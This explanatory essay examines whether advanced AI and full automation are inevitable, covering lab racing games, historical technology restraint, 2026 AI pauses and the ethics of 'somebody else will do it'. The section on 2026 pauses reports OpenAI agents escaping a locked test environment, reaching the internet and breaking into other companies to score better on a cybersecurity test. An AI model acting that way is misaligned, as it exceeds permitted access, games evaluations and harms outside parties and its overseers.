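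But people had begun to delegate work in other products. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. People writing a blog post or article with Claude typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, its product for office work, but write one prompt in Claude Code, a product designed for agents. Anthropic also found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

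This looks like the start of what Barnett and colleagues predicted, but some of the evidence points the other way. Anthropic found that people in countries that use Claude heavily are less inclined to hand over whole tasks than people elsewhere. In chat and Cowork, conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations have about 50% more turns than those about work in the worst-paid third, so people seem to stay involved in the most valuable work.

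Product design may matter as well. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and even among Sonnet models alone, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Part of that gap must come from people opening Claude Code when they already want to delegate. Still, the gap suggests that the same technology can be more of a tool or more of an agent depending on what a company builds around it.

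Apart from the GitHub figure, these numbers describe one company's customers, and none measures employment. A programmer can automate a task with one prompt, spend an hour checking the result, and still have a job.

### Two laboratories, two games

Whether a laboratory does better by racing depends on what it stands to gain and lose, though competition may make it feel that it has to race. Suppose two laboratories each choose between racing and being careful, which means testing each system thoroughly before building the next. The table gives their scores in two versions of this game, which differ only in the score a laboratory gets if it races while the other is careful.

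| What the laboratories do | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races, one is careful | racer 4, careful laboratory 0 | racer 2, careful laboratory 0 |

In Game 1, a laboratory always does better by racing. Against a careful rival it earns 4 points instead of 3, and against a racing rival it earns 1 instead of 0. Both laboratories therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each laboratory gains by breaking it. But if a government fined every racer more than 1 point, a laboratory would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

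In Game 2, the lone racer gets only 2, because a rushed system endangers its maker too. Each laboratory now does best by matching the other. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, because a laboratory that starts racing alone drops from 3 to 2, and one that slows down alone drops from 1 to 0.

Which of these happens depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. If a laboratory thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, being careful earns it 3*p* on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is therefore better when *p* is above one half. At 70% confidence, being careful earns 2.1 and racing earns 1.7, so the laboratory is careful. Now suppose its managers read that the race is inevitable, and their confidence falls to 40%. Being careful now earns 1.2 and racing earns 1.4, so they race. If the rival's managers have read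 the same thing, they race too, and the prediction comes true because both laboratories believed it.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who collected multiple discoveries, named this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that collapses because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In Game 1 the prediction would be true but harmless, since racing beats care by 1 point whatever *p* is. In Game 2 the prediction can cause the race. The difference between the games also affects how useful public statements are. When the heads of rival laboratories supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, they gave each other some reason to expect restraint. That might be enough in Game 2, but in Game 1 it would achieve nothing without enforcement.

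Which game the laboratories are in depends on how dangerous a rushed system would be to them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can stably pace themselves, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in Game 2. Faster safety research favours pacing, though even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

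This is encouraging, because selfish firms could slow down without a government making them. But they would have to believe in the danger. A firm that thinks the risk is low will act as if it were in Game 1, even if it is wrong.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it, so the danger cancels out when each side compares moving now with waiting. Fear of coming second then drives both into a "fatalistic equilibrium". The disagreement seems to depend on whether a laboratory can make itself safer by holding back. It gains very little if its rival will release a dangerous system next month regardless, but a great deal if the rival would slow down in response.

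### How much safety would racing teams give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) quantifies the danger with a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

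Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

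The table shows the results when *µ* = 1, which means that giving up all precautions is worth as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The comparisons are informative, but the percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every row. This matters for governments because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't bear to fall behind a rival might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. Extra teams raise the risk here, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters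 much more than risk-taking. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry's resources among more firms also shifts effort towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

In an older model, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Real laboratories make these choices repeatedly, so the newer result is the better guide, and it supports openness about what they have built.

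### Water above the ocean

Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to their essay, is also determinist, and argues that the way a society produces its wealth largely predicts what the society is like. Rice farmers have to share irrigation and agree on when to drain their fields, while wheat suits separate family farms. Societies that farm with hoes tend to be less patriarchal than those that plough, because ploughing rewards physical strength and women do more of the valuable work when farming is done with hoes. Rulers who live off oil have less reason to treat their citizens well. The paper warns that AI could put every government in that position by ending its need for its citizens' labour.

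The essay points out that a good deal of the world's water has not flowed to the bottom. Lakes and glaciers hold some of it miles above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live by their own rules in one of the world's richest countries. But a state with a modern army protects them, and the essay concedes that a feudal neighbour would have conquered such a society. Whole countries have no such protector, so they would find it harder to opt out of competition.

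The essay's better argument is that how a society reaches an outcome matters even if the outcome is fixed. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. The Americans broke away quickly. Canada and Australia took over power gradually and peacefully. In India, independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Someone certain in 1900 that India would govern itself would still have had good reason to work for a peaceful transfer of power.

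The author takes the same attitude to AI. He or she opposes a halt by the United States alone and wants self-driving cars on the roads soon, because delay leads to more deaths. But the author also argues that speeding up AI in general leaves societies less time to prepare for engineered plagues and cyberattacks, and that anyone who wants to speed it up should have to show that the benefits are worth it.

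## Has a useful technology ever been held back?

If competition forces societies to adopt whatever works, there should be few powerful technologies that people could have built but didn't. Human cloning looks like one, and so does nuclear power, at least in the United States, where no reactor begun after 1978 produced electricity until 2023. Barnett and colleagues raise both cases and argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". In their view, governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use, but they won't go without it.

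The table compares the six cases in their essay with biological weapons, which they leave out.

| Technology | What held it back | Incentive to build it | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | National bans and public disgust | Weak, because a clone takes some 20 years to grow up | Ordinary reproduction, IVF | Since the late 1990s | It still holds |
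| Nuclear power (United States) | Safety rules, local opposition, rising costs | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, dams | About 45 years | A few new reactors, at high cost |
| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty, pressure from the great powers | Very strong | An ally's nuclear protection | Over 50 years for most countries | Nine countries have them, and the rest still hold back |
| Biological weapons | Treaties of 1925 and 1972, a strong taboo | Moderate, because germs are hard to aim | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Over 50 years, officially | The Soviet Union cheated, but no country openly has a programme |
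| Textile machinery (Britain) | Bans on exporting it | Strong | Buying British yarn and cloth | About 70 years on paper | Emigrants and smugglers took the designs abroad, and Parliament repealed the bans in 1843 |
| Strong encryption (United States) | Export controls, a plan for government access | Strong, especially for online trade | Weaker encryption | The access plan lasted about three years | The software spread, and the government relaxed most controls in 2000 |
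| Printing press (Catholic Europe) | Licensing and censorship | Strong | Scribes | Centuries, with many leaks | Banned books circulated anyway, and most states later gave up licensing |

### Slow payoffs and easy substitutes

Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning would bring benefits too slowly to be a test of determinism. Even a perfected method would take decades to give a country any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning people became feasible. This is a good point, since even if a government had cloned its best physicists in 2000, the clones would only be promising people in their mid-twenties now. But if cloning doesn't test determinism, it can't count as evidence for it either.

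They reply that restraint on nuclear power was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. This is partly right, but restraint also helped make the substitutes look cheap. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. American reactors followed this pattern until about 1970, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an article by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Building costs also rose in France, where the state backed nuclear power, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Still, a society that turns away from a technology early may help make the alternatives the better choice later.

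AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that resisted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched these cases for AI Impacts, notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that the actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

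Barnett and colleagues would rather judge humanity by nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than anything that could replace them. The case supports them on whether the technology would come. The United States built a bomb within a few years of deciding to try, and the Soviet Union had one by 1949. The case supports them much less on who would end up with the weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although many others could build them. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made.

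Many of the countries that held back from building nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American protection. Barnett and colleagues could fairly call this protection a substitute, but if even nuclear weapons have a substitute, it is hard to think of a technology that doesn't.

A country can sign a weapons ban and still break it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty had no inspections, so other governments could suspect cheating but not prove it.

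### Stopping an invention and stopping its spread

The attempts to control machinery, encryption and printing all failed, but in each case the technology already existed and a government was trying to control who had it or what they did with it. These failures may therefore be weaker support for determinism than they appear.

Britain began banning exports of textile machinery in the 1770s. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped rebuild the machines there from memory. Two centuries later, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. American officials investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. King Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535 but backed down within weeks.

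Heninger thinks preventing innovation is much easier than preventing copying. Once a technology exists, other people can see what it is good for, obtain the designs and hire people with the skills. Innovation is more fragile because it tends to happen in a few places that have money, educated people and a reliable legal system. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, a replacement usually doesn't appear in another country.

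If Heninger is right, we can learn a lot from the three failures about AI models whose weights are already public, but less about a system that nobody has trained yet. A government that wanted to recall a public model would be in the position of the officials who investigated Zimmermann.

Even copying an existing technology can be slow. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire had no press printing in Turkish until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, although Jews in Constantinople had been printing in Hebrew since the 1490s. Historians disagree about how much of the delay came from official hostility and how much from a lack of demand.

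### Temptations that people resisted

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Heninger has investigated two cases besides nuclear power.

One example is geoengineering, in particular spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Large countries have not done it, and they say there is too little research to know that it is safe. The research is lacking largely because most climate scientists oppose it and some environmental groups campaign against individual experiments.

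The other is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The restraint came mostly from ethics boards, which have more incentive to forbid a trial than to approve it. People will blame a board for approving a trial that goes wrong, but hardly anyone will blame it for the deaths that a forbidden trial would have prevented.

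In both cases, scientists and officials regarded certain things as unacceptable, so no world government or police force had to stop anyone. But such norms can collapse. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts' main reason to doubt these examples is that the people who could have acted might not have collected the benefits. Pfizer would have saved many lives by finishing its vaccine earlier, but it might not have sold many more doses. Geoengineering is a better example here, because a large country could expect to gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year for itself, more than the direct cost. But its benefits are mostly decades away, so Barnett and colleagues could again say that the payoff is too slow. AI companies expect to collect a large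 share of the value they create, and soon, which makes AI a stronger temptation than anything AI Impacts has studied.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and human gene editing. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison for it. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

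Grace adds that economic forces are often weak even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

The list is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Grace did not investigate most of the cases in depth, and many of them are delays, or bans that apply only in some countries. She also makes an argument about AI that doesn't depend on the list. If a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever switched it on, there is no economic incentive to build one, though somebody might still do so by mistake. The argument only helps if the people in charge believe in the danger, and many of them don't.

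She also criticises people who treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Heninger finds that most of the global pauses in his examples have lasted about 50 years. In 2023 Barnett argued that steadily accumulating regulation might hold back AI research for that long too, although he thought an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. That argument is in tension with the essay he co-wrote two years later. The essay allows for delay, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but a 50-year delay would outlast the careers of nearly everyone now working on AI.

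### What would prove each side wrong?

Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, then limit this to technologies with a decisive advantage. Drago objects that no evidence could refute the limited claim, because any technology that nobody builds can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage. Drago also argues that people have steered technology even where the economic case was poor, as with the Moon landings and early solar power.

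The complaint is justified, because Barnett and colleagues never specify how large the advantage must be, how fast it must come or how good a substitute has to be. But they could fix this by setting these thresholds in advance. Someone could then ask historians to rate a hundred possible technologies on all three, using only documents from before anyone knew the outcome, and check which ones people built.

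A clear counterexample would be a technology that several rivals could build, that advisers expected to bring large gains within about five years, that had no substitute, and that nobody built for thirty years. No case in the table meets all these conditions, so none refutes the narrow claim. But the claim has had few hard tests, because governments have rarely worked together to prevent a technology of this kind before it existed.

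Believers in restraint can protect their view just as easily by saying, whenever a ban fails, that nobody tried hard enough. They should also name an observation that would change their minds. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, inspected each other's data centres and set heavy penalties, and laboratories still broke the limit within two or three years, that might be bad luck. A second such failure would make restraint look hopeless.

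If companies in both countries instead stayed for ten years below a capability level they knew how to reach and could profit from, that would count heavily against Barnett and colleagues' claim that such technologies can't be forgone.

Some differences between AI and the historical cases make AI easier to hold back, and others make it harder. Heninger points out that training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. But anyone can copy finished software in minutes, and AI researchers can work from almost anywhere. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI, because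 a single system might endanger everyone. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the risk.

### The short pauses of 2026

Nothing that happened in 2026 meets any of these conditions, but governments and companies did hold AI back several times for short periods.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

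The controls worked at once, unlike those on encryption, because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and could cut off access. They would not have worked on a model with open weights. The withdrawal affected when customers could use the models and, for 19 days, who had them. It did not affect whether such models would exist, since Anthropic had already built them.

The next restraint came from a company, OpenAI. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had since paused, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Its largest planned reinforcement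 learning run was still on hold.

During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring, which it expected to add about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. It also moved safety research into the new, more secure systems ahead of other work. As a result, some safeguards came before the next big training run rather than after it. OpenAI presumably wouldn't have paid for this if it had seen no danger to itself.

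But the delay was short. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on the market, and so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

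OpenAI stopped again in late September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI then barred internet access during such training. This small change in the form of the technology, or at least in how OpenAI makes it, may outlast the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

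OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while training was suspended. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). By early December the company's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

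These pauses delayed OpenAI's models by only days or weeks, whereas restraint on nuclear power lasted decades, and OpenAI always intended to resume. But they show that a leading company can stop briefly despite competition. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### Employees ask for a brake

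*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that AI company employees published in July, addresses longer delays. It lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for tools that would make a pause possible, rather than for a pause itself, because companies and countries face strong pressure not to slow down alone and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The temporary worldwide cut in computing power that Buterin proposed would be one such tool.

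Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but not all the signatories seem to see it that way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge would achieve little in a true prisoner's dilemma, but it could be enough in a situation like Game 2, where each laboratory does best by matching its rival.

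The companies had not reached that point by September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui reported that an agreement could be difficult to reach. The letter is about when more powerful AI will arrive and whether protections will come first. So far it has changed neither, because it asks for a way to slow development but does not create one.

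### Amodei's proposals and the objections

The wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models is one part of the law that Amodei proposed in November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Developers would also have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei also described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

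The waiting period's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If laboratories could produce a much stronger model every six months, six generations would take three years without the rule and four to four and a half years with it, assuming each wait added its full length to the schedule. If AI sped up research so much that a generation took only one month, six generations would take six months without the rule and 18 to 24 months with it. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

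David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers. But even if the rules would favor large companies, that is no reason to think they couldn't work.

Safety advocates had worried about the opposite problem a month earlier, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. They called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.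 The power to stop training that Amodei now proposes would be worth little if Congress wrote it so that the government couldn't use it until catastrophe was close.

The hardest objection to answer is that slowing down alone would hand China the lead, which Axios reports is a fear among American laboratories and officials. Two 90-day waits add up to about six months, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. An American law could therefore use up much of the country's lead within two generations of models unless China accepted similar limits. Condon reports that in September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. Trump later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

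## Does inevitability excuse those who hasten the outcome?

An engineer with a job offer from Mechanize may think that nobody is going to stop full automation, so she may as well take the salary. This reasoning mixes the claim that nobody can change the outcome with the claim that she can't change it because somebody else would take her place. The second claim is much harder to answer.

### The idle argument

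The earliest surviving full version of the Idle Argument is in Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC. In it, a sick person sees no point in calling a doctor. Cicero observed that anyone who followed the argument would do nothing for the rest of their life.

According to Cicero, Chrysippus supported his reply about the doctor by distinguishing simple predictions from compound ones. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple if the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because it can't come true unless Laius sleeps with his wife. Similarly, the wrestler Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, so if the match is fated, the opponent is too. Chrysippus called such events "confatal".

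"Software will do all office work by 2045" is partly a prediction that people will build the software. Determinism doesn't support fatalism here, because even if earlier causes determine what the engineers will choose, it doesn't follow that the software would appear whatever they chose. Similarly, a house can depend on its thermostat to stay warm even though the thermostat has no free will.

The philosopher Carneades thought Chrysippus had missed the real difficulty. If earlier causes fix everything, they also fix whether you call the doctor, so nothing is in your power. Carneades was sure that some things are in our power, so he concluded that fate does not govern everything. Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder, which needs a push to start moving but rolls because of its shape. In the same way, a job offer may prompt the engineer to act, but whether she accepts depends on what she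 is like, so the decision is still hers.

Scholars still argue about whether the Stoics had a complete answer. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds many of Alexander's objections to the Stoics unconvincing, but holds that one version of the Idle Argument succeeds. The dispute offers engineers little excuse, because if determinism removed all responsibility, it would excuse a saboteur who burned down a data centre as fully as the people who built it.

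Chrysippus's wrestling example also gives her a better excuse. Milo needs an opponent, but not any particular one. If ten wrestlers have come to Olympia hoping to fight him, each can truthfully say, "If I withdraw, Milo will still have a match."

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of this excuse in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family, which is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously.

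Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's happiness, so Williams thought they would obviously tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is absurd to expect a man to set aside convictions he has built his life around just because other people's plans have made that the most useful choice.

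Williams did not think people should always refuse to do harm themselves. In his other example, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

Some safety-minded AI laboratories reason like the older chemist in Williams's story. The best argument for George taking the job is that he would do it less eagerly than his rival. Mechanize can't use that argument, because Barnett and colleagues want automation to come sooner and are recruiting people who, like the rival, want to help.

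The philosopher Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their results, but he still criticized the excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he noted that it would cover almost anything, since one can always find someone to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He thought people who use the excuse usually leave out some of the effects of their choice. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing may also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

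Glover admitted that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. But a programmer whom an AI company wants to hire probably has other offers, and the company presumably thinks she is better than the next candidate.

Glover also thought that Williams's view could become self-indulgent, because other people may suffer when we refuse to take part in something we think is wrong. He distinguished between admiring someone and thinking they did the right thing. We might admire George for refusing and still think he should have accepted.

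### Many small harms

The engineer may admit that she would make some difference but say that it is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story about 100 bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. A week later the bandits return, now with scruples. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, yet each bandit can say that he did no villager any noticeable harm.

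Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one bean from each of 100 people's lunches, and each lunch contains 100 beans. Each bandit has taken 100 beans in total, so each is responsible for the loss of a whole lunch.

Dividing up a harm like this works less well when somebody is waiting to take your place. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) objected to giving each person a share of what a group achieves, and argued that we should look at the difference an action makes compared with the alternatives. Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You are one of the four, but you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, and a fifth person would then take your place. If we count shares, staying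 gives you credit for 25 lives and leaving gives you credit for only ten. But 100 people live if you stay and 110 live if you leave, so "somebody else will do it" is sometimes an excellent reason to do something else.

Parfit added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither person changes whether he dies, but together they kill him. Parfit later changed his mind about how to explain such cases, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

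His view that we shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people has held up better. Shrader-Frechette (1987) found his three main arguments for it highly questionable but agreed with the conclusion.

### Ten firms and one month

Suppose ten equally capable firms are trying to build a system that can do all office work, and that between them they will finish in five years. If one firm closes, the other nine hire most of its staff and the system arrives one month later. By staying in business, then, the firm brings the system forward by a month. It can't claim to make no difference, but its critics have no reason to blame it for everything the system ever does, since nearly all of that would have happened anyway.

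Later exits would probably cause longer delays, because fewer firms would be left to take over the work. Suppose, for example, that *n* firms need 60 × (10/*n*)^0.157 months. The exponent is set so that the first exit adds one month.

| Firms still working | Months until the system arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | None |
| 9 | 61 | 1 month |
| 5 | 67 | 7 months |
| 2 | 77 | 17 months |
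| 1 | 86 | 26 months |
| 0 | No date | Until somebody else builds it |

Each of the ten firms can correctly say that its own departure would delay the system by only a month, because the other nine would continue. These individual delays add up to less than a year, but they understate how much the firms control together. If nine left, the delay would be more than two years, and if all ten left, it would last until one came back or a newcomer caught up.

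The joint effect matters to anyone who can influence all ten firms, even if Parfit was right in 1988 that we can judge each firm by its own effects. A government deciding whether to pass a law should look at the bottom of the table, while a founder deciding whether to close a company should start near the top.

Kagan (2011) describes a harder puzzle, in which many people together cause a bad result but no one person's action seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. The AI firms are not in that position, because each can change the timing of the outcome by a month. If a firm has 300 engineers, that month averages about two and a half hours per engineer. That sounds negligible, but the change affects everyone in the world.

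The figure for a real company could be much more or less than a month. Mechanize makes training environments. If it closed, AI laboratories could presumably make their own or buy them elsewhere, so the closure may delay advanced AI by only days. It might even speed up AI development if the staff moved to a company that used them better.

But a firm's departure could have a larger effect by changing what other firms do. Glover called this kind of process a spiral. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people stop buying it. If one laboratory's exit persuaded two others to leave, it would be responsible for more than the month of delay from its own departure. Likewise, a company that persuades others to join the race is responsible for more than its own effect on the pace. Expectations about what rivals will do can also be self-fulfilling.

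### The charge of technocalvinism

Barnett and colleagues write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the automation of all work or to wait for others to begin it. But an engineer could also campaign for regulation, build tools that assist workers, or find ways to make automation safer. Barnett and colleagues think such efforts won't change where society ends up, but they accept that barriers can delay its arrival there. If people can delay automation, those who don't want to hasten it can do more than wait.

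jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, separates three messages that talk of inevitable AI tends to run together: that you can't stop it, that you shouldn't stop it, and that you should build it as fast as you can. We can't stop death either, but hardly anyone concludes that we should bring it about as quickly as possible.

Drago calls the view he finds in the Mechanize essay "technocalvinism", which he defines as the idea that technological development is preordained and beyond human control, leaving you blameless for your actions. The name comes from John Calvin, the sixteenth-century theologian who taught that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned.

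Drago argues that Mechanize shouldn't need to recruit if the future is inevitable, and compares its recruiting with the behaviour of earlier believers in inevitability. Karl Marx wrote a pamphlet urging on a revolution he thought history guaranteed. Calvin, who in Drago's view "behaved like he was wrong", preached tirelessly to people whose fate he believed God had already settled.

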